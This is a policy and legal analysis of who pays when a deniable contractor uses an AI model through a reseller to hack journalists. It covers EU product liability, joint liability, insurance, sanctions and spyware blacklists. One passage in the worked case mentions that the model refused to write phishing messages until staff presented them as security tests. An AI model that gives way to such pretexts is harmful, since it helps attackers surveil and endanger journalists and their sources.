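Under the EU AI Act, an integrator that turns a general model into a tool for judging visa applications would take on the provider's duties for that tool. The original provider must still supply information and technical help, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. This division is sensible because the integrator knows the tool's purpose and the original provider knows the model. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the main high-risk duties to December 2027.

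Article 25 would do little for the journalists. A reseller that only passes on access doesn't become the provider, and writing deceptive emails is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act also works mainly through regulators and fines, so a victim would still need another law to claim damages.

The Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation does the work, including a private contractor. To claim this exclusion, however, a deniable contractor would have to tell the regulator whose national security it was serving. It would also lose the exclusion if it used the same system for its ordinary corporate clients. The provider's general model stays within the Act in any case, because the provider sells it to everyone.

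### A product law that leaves out spying

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems and cloud software, and has no exclusion for military products. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses. A distributor may also be liable if no responsible company in the EU can be found and the distributor doesn't name its supplier within a month.

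The directive provides compensation only to individuals, and only for certain kinds of damage. According to its preamble, a privacy violation alone does not qualify for compensation.

| Harm to someone in the worked case | Does the directive cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| The contractor reads and copies a journalist's mail | No |
| The discovery causes her a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes, if a defect caused it |
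| The contractor destroys her family photographs | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| The contractor destroys her work files | No, because she used them professionally |
| The email company pays for an investigation | No, because it is not an individual |
| State A detains a source | Not for the lost liberty alone, though an injury in custody might count |

Even for the harms it covers, the directive imposes liability only if the product is defective. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, taking account of its foreseeable use. A model that writes phishing messages for anyone who asks might be defective. The model in the worked case refused until the staff presented their requests as security tests, and the provider would reply that no model can detect every lie. A court would probably ask how well competing models resisted the same excuse. The directive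 also excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity.

European data protection law fills part of this gap, since it allows compensation for distress and for loss of control over personal data. But it mainly applies to whoever decides why and how the data is used, which here means the contractor and perhaps the ministry. A company that processes data for a customer is liable only if it breaches its own duties under that law or the customer's lawful instructions. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make fault by AI companies easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Most claims against the reseller and the provider would therefore depend on national negligence law.

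### Dividing a 10 million euro loss

Suppose a court values the total losses at €10 million and assigns 60 per cent of the responsibility to the contractor, 25 per cent to the reseller and 15 per cent to the provider. If all three can pay, they owe €6 million, €2.5 million and €1.5 million respectively. If the contractor is insolvent and can pay nothing, the liability rule determines who bears its €6 million share.

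| Rule | Reseller pays | Provider pays | Victims go without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each company owes only its own share | €2.5 million | €1.5 million | €6 million |
| Joint liability; both can pay | €6.25 million | €3.75 million | Nothing |
| Joint liability; the reseller has only €1 million | €1 million | €9 million | Nothing |

Under joint liability, the victims can collect the whole sum from any liable company, which may then claim contributions from the others. The second row shows the result if the court divides the contractor's unpaid share in proportion to the other companies' shares. The reseller bears 62.5 per cent of the loss (25/(25 + 15)) and the provider 37.5 per cent. Some American states use a compromise, under which only a defendant with at least half the responsibility can owe more than its own share. In this example, the result is the same as in the first row.

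Joint liability can make a provider that was 15 per cent responsible pay 90 per cent of the damages. This looks harsh, but without it most of the loss would fall on victims who were not responsible. Joint liability also gives providers a reason to avoid resellers that could not pay a judgment. But it encourages claimants to pursue the richest company, and a provider with a weak connection to the harm may settle to avoid the risk of a large bill. A reasonable compromise would limit joint liability to companies that had a specific warning and the power to act on it, while the others would owe only their own shares. The Product Liability Directive is stricter. It makes every company liable for the same damage owe the full amount, even if an outsider's crime contributed to it.

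### Fault or strict liability

Under a fault rule, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would probably prevent. If reviewing a flagged account costs €200 and one in 57 flagged accounts is a front, finding each front costs about €11,400. If even one front in a hundred would otherwise cause a €10 million loss, the average loss is €100,000 per front, and reviews that usually prevent that loss cost far less than they save.

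A fault rule rewards companies that take care, and it suits a general-purpose product with mostly honest users. Its weakness is that victims have to prove what the provider should have done, using records that only the provider has. Courts are also reluctant to make a company responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime. In many countries, negligence law provides little or no compensation for distress or lost privacy unless somebody has suffered an injury.

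Strict liability would make the supplier pay whether or not it had been careless. Victims would no longer need to argue about how much the supplier should have spent on monitoring, and the supplier would have a reason to reconsider risky sales even when its precautions met the usual standard. Strict liability goes too far for an ordinary hosted model, because almost any service can help a criminal, and a supplier that paid for every customer's crimes would have to watch everyone closely or serve only large companies. Contractors could also turn to open-weight models whose developers have no money and no control over the user.

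Strict liability makes more sense for a reseller that cannot identify its customer. European product law already makes a distributor liable in some cases if it fails to name its supplier. A similar rule for customers could make a reseller owe a business customer's share of the damages if it couldn't identify that customer. Keeping a name and a verified company registration is easy, and a relay that sells anonymity would have to account for the risk in its prices. The rule wouldn't help against a relay operator who also hides their own identity.

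### Insurance and indemnities

Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of companies with too few assets to pay damages. Drivers in the EU must carry it, and so must the owners of large oil tankers under an international treaty. If the reseller in the third row of the table had a €5 million policy, it could pay €6 million, and the provider would owe €4 million instead of €9 million. An insurer might also demand a reseller's customer records before selling it a policy, and charge more if the records were poor.

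The main obstacle is insurers' reluctance to take on this kind of risk. They have few past claims to price it from, and they generally refuse to cover a customer's own deliberate wrongdoing, so a contractor whose business is hacking could not insure that work. They also exclude wars and some attacks by governments. After the NotPetya malware damaged the drug company Merck in 2017, Merck's insurers refused to pay because several governments had blamed the Russian military for the attack. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, holding that the policies' exclusion for warlike action did not apply. Lloyd's of London had announced in August 2022 that cyber insurers in its market would have to exclude some state-backed attacks.

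Such exclusions are especially a problem with deniable contractors, because if the journalists proved that State A was behind the break-ins, they might give the reseller's insurer a reason not to pay. Any compulsory policy would have to cover victims whether or not a state was involved, perhaps up to a fixed limit. Requiring every small AI reseller to buy insurance would also be expensive and favour large cloud providers. The requirement would be easier to justify for companies that sell to governments or resell advanced hacking capabilities.

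An indemnity is a promise by one company to cover another's losses. The contractor might indemnify the reseller, which might indemnify the provider. These promises cost little and let the parties assign the risk to whichever company controls it. But they only move money between companies, and they offer protection only if the company that made the promise can pay. In the second row of the table, the reseller would owe the provider's €3.75 million as well as its own €6.25 million, for a total of €10 million. If the reseller couldn't pay, the provider would be exposed again. Courts may also refuse to enforce a promise to cover deliberate wrongdoing.

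A state client can offer better protection from liability than a contractor can. In 2008 Congress shielded American telephone companies from lawsuits over their help with warrantless surveillance. A ministry could instead sign an indemnity, but a ministry that wants to deny involvement in the operation has a strong reason not to. A written promise to cover the contractor's liability for hacking would be some of the best evidence that the ministry had ordered it.

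### Who would pay in the worked case

The journalists' best claim against a supplier is a negligence claim against the reseller. The reseller had the contractor's name, a specific warning and the power to close the account, yet it accepted an excuse it could have checked with one telephone call. The screening duties discussed earlier would strengthen the claim if they were law, because a court could then measure the reseller's conduct against a written standard.

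The reseller would have good grounds to reply that it couldn't have prevented the break-ins before the warning, and that closing the account might only have delayed the later ones, because the contractor could have switched to another supplier or an open-weight model. The timing strongly supports the claim of the two people arrested in the fourth month, but they would need to show that the contractor stole the messages naming them after the reseller should have acted.

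The provider is harder to sue successfully. It noticed the problem, warned the reseller and suspended the account after the complaint. But it did nothing for three months after the warning, although it had the right to demand the customer's name. Under American rules like those in *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, a claim that the provider aided the hacking would probably fail, because it gave the contractor no special help and didn't know the contractor's identity. A negligence claim has a somewhat better chance if the court accepts that the provider owed strangers a duty to follow up its own warning. The 15 per cent share in the example is plausible only if the court accepts that duty.

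The provider could also sue the reseller for failing to enforce the usage rules, as WhatsApp sued over its terms, and demand the customer's records during the lawsuit. Those records might be more useful to the journalists than the damages, since they would connect the messages to a named firm.

If the contractor had used a relay, the relay's operator would be the obvious defendant, because it could read the requests and had chosen a business that hides customers from the provider. The journalists would still need its logs to prove that it knew about this contractor. If the relay had deceived the provider, the provider would be less closely connected to the harm than in the original case and would have a stronger claim of its own. If the contractor had run an open-weight model, the developer would have had no account to monitor and would have received no warning. The journalists would have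 to recover their losses from the contractor or the ministry that hired it.

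## Sanctions, licences and procurement bans

Lawsuits against a contractor or its suppliers can take more than a decade, and the victims must first find out whom to sue. A government can act sooner because it can freeze a firm's money, cut off its supplies or stop buying from it without winning a case in court. The US Treasury, for example, needs only "reason to believe" that somebody meets the conditions for sanctions, and the target has to challenge the decision afterwards.

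| Tool | What it does to the firm | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asset freeze | Banks block its money, and nobody under the government's jurisdiction may pay or supply it | Business in countries that don't join in |
| Export blacklist | Suppliers need a licence to send it goods, software or technology | Selling its own products and raising money |
| Visa ban | Its owners and staff can't enter the country | The company's business |
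| Licence to sell services abroad | It needs approval for its foreign work and commits an offence without it | Work that the law doesn't cover, or a move to another country |
| Exclusion from government purchasing | It can't win public contracts, usually for a fixed period | Private and foreign clients |

A Treasury freeze automatically covers any company in which sanctioned people own at least half. The Commerce Department's export blacklist, the Entity List, names companies individually. In September 2025 the department extended it to companies at least half owned by listed firms (Miller Chevalier, 2026), but it soon suspended the change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until 10 January 2027. Until then, American suppliers may sell to a listed firm's unlisted subsidiary,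 provided the goods don't end up with the parent.

An owner can also get around ownership rules by putting the shares in a relative's name. In March 2023 an EU court annulled the sanctions on the mother of Wagner's head, Yevgeny Prigozhin, because the evidence showed little more than their family relationship. The court was right to require more than a family tie, but further evidence can be difficult to get when the relative is a front.

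### Three attempts to control military firms

Blackwater lost its work in Baghdad after the Nisour Square shootings. Iraq refused it an operating licence in January 2009, and the State Department let its contract there expire. Many of its guards joined Triple Canopy, which took over the work. Blackwater renamed itself Xe Services in 2009 and Academi in 2011. A 2013 opinion article on Common Dreams cites these name changes as a way for companies to limit damage to their reputations.

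Blackwater's subsidiaries were probably more useful to it than its new names. A Senate inquiry found that it had created more than 30 subsidiaries and shell companies, partly to win contracts without using the Blackwater name. One of them, Paravant, trained Afghan soldiers as a subcontractor to Raytheon. In 2010 the parent company agreed to pay $42 million over export violations and remained eligible for government contracts. The US government, which still needed guards, never imposed a purchasing ban across all its agencies, so the company's survival is weak evidence on whether such a ban can work.

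Wagner did not need American contracts, and the African governments that hired it were free to keep paying, sometimes with mining rights, after the United States sanctioned the group in 2017 and the EU did so in 2021. The US Treasury also sanctioned Meroe Gold, a mining company in Sudan linked to Prigozhin, but reporters later found its business operating under another name. Even the freeze on Prigozhin's own money had exceptions. In 2021 the British Treasury licensed payments to lawyers suing a journalist on his behalf for linking him to Wagner.

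After Prigozhin's death in 2023, Russia's defence ministry moved much of the African operation into Africa Corps, which Britain sanctioned in November 2024. Wagner announced its departure from Mali in June 2025, and Africa Corps stayed. Sanctions did not end the business, but the move to Africa Corps made it harder for Russia to disown, because a force under the defence ministry is much easier to attribute to the state than a company that officially did not exist.

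South Africa's Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act of 1998 bans mercenary activity and requires a government licence for other military help abroad, including advice and training. The best-known firm it affected was Executive Outcomes, whose helicopters and artillery had helped Sierra Leone's government drive back rebels. The company closed at the end of 1998, probably in part because of the new law.

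Prosecutors brought few cases under the act, and several ended in plea bargains with modest penalties. In 2005 Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, admitted helping to finance a helicopter linked to a coup plot in Equatorial Guinea and paid a three-million-rand fine. Thousands of South Africans took security jobs in Iraq, mostly without approval. Parliament passed a stricter law in 2006, but the government did not bring it into force for well over a decade. The licensing law could close a visible company in Pretoria but did much less to stop former soldiers from taking jobs with foreign firms.

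American law has dealt with that problem more successfully in at least one hacking case. In 2021 three former members of the US military and intelligence services agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve charges over their work for a company in the UAE, which they had helped to build tools for breaking into phones. One charge was that they had provided defence services without an American licence. The company's foreign registration did not protect them, because the licensing duty applied to them personally. Prosecutors also didn't have to prove that the hacking was legally an act of the UAE. The penalty was light, since the men avoided prison, but a licensing offence is easier to prove than most of the wrongs in the worked case.

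### Spyware firms on the blacklist

Commercial spyware is the digital trade closest to hired hacking, and governments have tried nearly every tool against it. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO Group and a smaller Israeli firm, Candiru, on the Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to sell to them, and applications face a "presumption of denial", according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021).

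The listing damaged NSO's finances, although it did not forbid anyone to buy Pegasus. Within weeks the credit rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt. In 2022 the American defence company L3Harris dropped its plan to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected, and NSO laid off about 100 of its 700 employees. Some of this damage may have come from the bad publicity and lawsuits, including WhatsApp's, that NSO faced at the same time.

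NSO then looked for American owners and political help. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* reports that American investors bought the company in 2025. *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president* (Kahana, 2025) reports that in November its new president, David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, promised to get it off the blacklist. Miller Chevalier found that the Commerce Department removed nobody from the list in the first half of 2026, so NSO was still on it that summer.

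An order President Biden signed in March 2023 bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. An agency may still buy a product if it decides that the product poses neither risk. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has since bought software that can secretly take over phones, CBS News reported in July 2026 (*Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*).

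The United States used both export controls and financial sanctions against Intellexa, the group of companies behind the Predator spyware. It put Intellexa on the Entity List in July 2023 and froze the assets of two people and five companies in March 2024. One of the two was Sara Hamou, whom the Treasury called a specialist in offshore companies. The group kept selling, so the Treasury sanctioned five more people and another company in September 2024. ICIJ's *Notorious Predator spyware firm Intellexa hit with new US sanctions* reports that this additional company had allegedly enabled transactions worth tens of millions of dollars. The government also began refusing visas to people involved in the misuse of spyware, and applied that policy to 13 people in April 2024.

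In December 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Hamou and two others, according to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*. The Treasury told Reuters reporter Raphael Satter that each had shown steps to separate from Intellexa. Sanctions should end when someone really leaves, because otherwise people have less reason to leave. But the Treasury did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot check whether the three really left or only changed titles.

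### How brokers and resellers hide the seller

A blacklist works only if suppliers and customers can recognise the firms on it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Spyware Vendors' Nebulous Ecosystem Helps Them Evade Sanctions*, spyware makers evade sanctions partly through networks of related companies in several countries. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, a 2026 study based on interviews and published cases, reports that brokers in these networks usually sell one component, such as an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Resellers package and rebrand whole products, and often add training or technical support.

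Bangladesh's purchases show how a resale chain can hide where a product came from. The country bans direct trade with Israel, but in 2018 it bought Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought equipment that Passitora, an Intellexa company, had sold to Toru Group, a Swiss-run broker in the British Virgin Islands. In Mexico, resellers of Pegasus wrote vague contracts that named neither the product nor NSO, much as the contract in the worked case mentions only "media risk monitoring".

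The Atlantic Council's interviewees said that each broker adds 10 to 15 per cent to the price. If a researcher sells an exploit for $1 million and three brokers resell it one after another, the final buyer pays between $1.33 million and $1.52 million. A reseller charged Poland's anti-corruption bureau nearly $1.5 million on top of the price of Pegasus. Such markups may make the best tools too expensive for poorer governments. But these figures are anecdotal, and brokers would charge a markup even without sanctions, so nobody knows how much of the increase sanctions cause.

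The data on firms and investment are not encouraging either. American University's *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* reports that the first edition of the project's database covered 435 entities in 42 countries. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) puts the market at more than 500 entities by March 2026. Part of that increase must come from better research, because the entries include companies and people the researchers had previously missed. The 2025 update added 20 American investors, which the Atlantic Council calls a notable increase on the year before. The Entity List is an export blacklist and does not stop Americans from investing in a listed company, so these investments broke none of its rules.

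### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to coordinate governments' policies on commercial hacking tools and services. In April 2025 it produced a code for states, which 27 countries had signed by July 2026. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025) recommends limiting export licences to a specific final user and a defined lawful purpose. It also recommends that governments identify ways to penalise people who carry out or assist abuse, such as prosecution and financial or travel restrictions.

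The code is voluntary, and many of its commitments are weakly worded. Of its 47 listed practices, 17 commit governments only to exploring opportunities. These include excluding irresponsible sellers from public contracts and making suppliers disclose their own vendors and customers, probably the two most useful practices for exposing a chain.

In November 2026, fourteen governments adopted guidelines for commercial hacking firms (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). Under the guidelines, firms should vet customers, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. Firms face no penalty for ignoring them, and the organisers expect pressure to come from governments that buy hacking tools or license their export. The United States backed the guidelines, while human rights groups said they fell short (Starks,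 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*).

Governments' behaviour has apparently changed little so far. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) found little evidence that signatories handled these tools differently. It also found that spyware companies or their infrastructure remained in seven signatory countries, including the United States, France and Germany. The Accord is a coalition of technology companies, and spyware targets some of their products, so it has an interest in stricter rules. But its claim about where spyware companies are present is fairly easy to check.

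Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, notes that Israel and India, both home to important sellers, have stayed out of the process. He also quotes Alexandra Paulus, a German security researcher, who doubts that governments will voluntarily submit to an accountability mechanism, because many see spyware as important to national security. She nevertheless credits the process with starting new debates inside governments. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur, objects more fundamentally that the process normalises spyware by writing rules for its use.

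### What carries over to AI

An export blacklist would probably hurt an AI contractor less than it hurt NSO. American export law mainly controls transfers of goods, software and technical information. When a contractor uses a hosted model, the model stays on the provider's servers, and the Commerce Department has generally treated remote computing as a service outside these rules. An asset freeze suits hosted AI better because it already covers services. Congress could also require providers to get a licence before giving a listed firm access to advanced models, which would be far narrower than the June 2026 order against access by any foreign national.

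Governments could also list the resellers that supply hacking contractors. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted seven companies in Southeast Asia over the suspected diversion of AI chips to China (International Business Times, *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears*, 2026). One of them, Megaspeed, can no longer buy American technology without a licence (Bonifacic, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, 2026). A similar restriction on access to AI models could ruin an authorised reseller, whose business depends on a few providers. But a small reseller could close and reopen in far less time than the government took to restrict the chip companies, a delay that members of Congress criticised.

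Relay operators are harder to sanction because many are anonymous. Chainalysis found that 40 of the 100 relay services it surveyed took cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which track the value of an ordinary currency. Sanctions can reach this money because the issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze tokens in a particular wallet. But many sellers rely on Chinese payment services, over which an American freeze has much less power.

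Several governments now sanction hacking contractors by name. Britain sanctioned i-Soon in December 2025, and in July 2026 the EU sanctioned private companies along with Russian officers and hackers, according to Dominican Republic Post's *EU sanctions nine people over alleged Russian cyber-spying campaign* (2026). I-Soon's main customers were Chinese agencies that can pay it without a British bank. Losing foreign cloud and AI services might hurt such a firm more than losing foreign customers, at least until open-weight models can do the same work. Other hack-for-hire firms remain unlisted long after journalists have described their work. Reuters investigated Appin, an Indian firm, in 2023, but American lawmakers did not ask the Commerce Department to blacklist it until September 2026, according to a post in Techdirt's *entity list* archive.

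Purchasing rules could cover the companies in the chain that sell openly to governments. The Atlantic Council wants brokers and resellers that bid for American cyber contracts to disclose their suppliers, investors, subcontractors and parent companies. It also proposes a voluntary certificate whose holders would get export licences faster and have a better chance of winning contracts. For AI, a government could buy only from integrators and resellers that let an outside auditor inspect a sample of their customer files. The audit would have to include sister companies, because a firm could otherwise bid through a clean subsidiary and serve its deniable clients through another, as Blackwater's use of Paravant suggests.

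### Buyers that bind themselves

Like ICoCA membership, such rules matter most to companies that depend on government contracts, and a small reseller with no government customers could ignore them. A government that depends on one supplier for an important system will also hesitate to exclude it, as the United States hesitated with Blackwater.

Clingendael's *Curbing the proliferation of commercial spyware starts at the demand-side* argues that efforts to curb spyware should start with the governments that buy it. This could improve the conduct of firms that sell to careful governments but leave the rest unchanged. Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* predicts that the industry will split, with some companies serving Pall Mall signatories and others serving governments at high risk of abusing the tools. State A's ministry would buy from the second group.

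The United States has had trouble following its own rules. In April 2023 the *New York Times* reported that a US government contractor had used a front company's name to sign a secret deal for an NSO phone-tracking tool on 8 November 2021, five days after NSO's listing became public. When the White House asked the FBI to find out which agency was responsible, the bureau found that it was the client itself. It said the contractor had misled it about the tool's origin, and ended the contract. If that account is true, the FBI didn't know how its contractor got the results, which is what the ministry in the worked case would claim.

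In August 2026 President Trump authorised vetted American companies to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal organisations, according to *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs* (Edwards, 2026). Open authorisation is better than deniability because the government has less room to disown what the companies do. But other governments may copy the policy and define criminals more broadly. State A, for example, probably already has laws that make its exiled critics criminals.

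A state that both sanctions these firms and hires them has a conflict of interest. It may avoid sanctioning a useful supplier or lift the sanctions too early, and foreign governments can dismiss its sanctions as a way to protect favoured companies. It can also use exclusion for unrelated ends. The supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic punished a company for insisting on restrictions. *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that a presidential order of November 2026 lets agencies suspend or bar contractors that break new White House rules on their dealings with Congress. A contractor that fears losing government work for speaking to legislators is less likely to tell them about an operation they should stop.

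Governments could reduce the conflict of interest by having officials who don't buy hacking services decide on listings and removals, and by publishing the reasons for each removal. Few governments will want to give up that discretion, but publishing reasons would limit it less, and would have answered much of the criticism over Intellexa.

### Raising costs without closing firms

Supporters can defend sanctions even though firms reappear, because starting again is difficult. A new company needs bank accounts, suppliers and staff. Spyware intermediaries win business largely through word of mouth, so a renamed firm must tell its old clients who it is, and any of them might reveal it. The Record cites research suggesting that the use of Predator slowed in 2025, which is consistent with this view. But the researchers added that Intellexa had changed how it named its domains, so they might just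 have been finding less of its infrastructure.

Whether restarting costs enough to deter a contractor depends largely on how fast governments act. Suppose a contractor makes a profit of €50,000 a month and has to spend €200,000 to restart under a new name. If a government takes two years to list each new company, the contractor earns €1.2 million between listings and spends a sixth of it on restarting. If the government takes four months, the contractor earns €200,000 and spends all of it on restarting. American investigators needed nearly seven years to take down the QTFY group's platforms. AI may make restarting cheaper, because a small firm can copy its tools to new machines and needs to bring fewer employees with it.

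It makes sense to sanction the founders as well as the company, since a firm can change its name more easily than people can change their identities. But imposing sanctions faster risks more mistakes, and a wrongly sanctioned person can lose access to a bank account overnight and spend years trying to get off the list. Governments could start with a short freeze that lapses unless an independent reviewer confirms the evidence.

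Another worry is that pressure will only drive the trade underground. An analysis published in Lawfare found it unclear how far governments can shape the formal market without doing so. A deniable contractor is already partly underground, so this risk is a stronger reason to be careful with legitimate security researchers than to leave such a contractor alone.

### The tools applied to the worked case

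| Tool | Who could use it | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asset freeze | States D and E, against the contractor and its founders | The provider must stop serving the contractor, and corporate clients with business in either state will probably leave |
| Export blacklist | State D, against the contractor | It stops shipments of equipment but may not cover a hosted model |
| Visa ban | State E and its allies, against the founders and the ministry's official | It is inconvenient for them but costs the firm little |
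| Licence to sell services abroad | State B, against the contractor | The firm must disclose its client and its work, or break the law by staying silent |
| Exclusion from purchasing | States B to E, against the contractor and the reseller | It barely affects the contractor, but could hurt the reseller if it sells to governments |

The asset freeze would be the most damaging, because half of the contractor's income comes from ordinary companies, and few of them would risk trouble with their banks to keep a media-monitoring service. State A could replace the lost income, but the firm would then depend entirely on the ministry and would no longer have the commercial work that made it look respectable. Complete dependence would also make it easier for State E to show that the firm was in effect an organ of State A.

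A freeze would almost certainly come too late for the nine journalists. The operation lasted five months, and State E would need time to trace the messages to the firm. A freeze would mainly help the contractor's next targets. State E could act on weaker evidence than a court would require, but it would still need the provider's logs and the name of the reseller's customer.

Only the licensing requirement could have applied before the first break-in. State B would have to define the licensed activity broadly enough to include collecting private information for a foreign government, since no contract for "media risk monitoring" will mention hacking. The contractor could then either name the ministry or commit an offence by hiding it, and State B could prosecute that offence without proving who read the stolen mail. The contractor might instead move to a country without such a law. If State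 B's law also covered its residents wherever they worked, employees who wanted to stay in State B would have to leave the firm or risk prosecution.

If the contractor had used a relay, State D could order its providers to cut off the relay's accounts, but it might not know whom to sanction. If the contractor had used an open-weight model, there would be no AI service to cut off, but a freeze would still apply to the contractor's bank accounts, rented servers and corporate clients.
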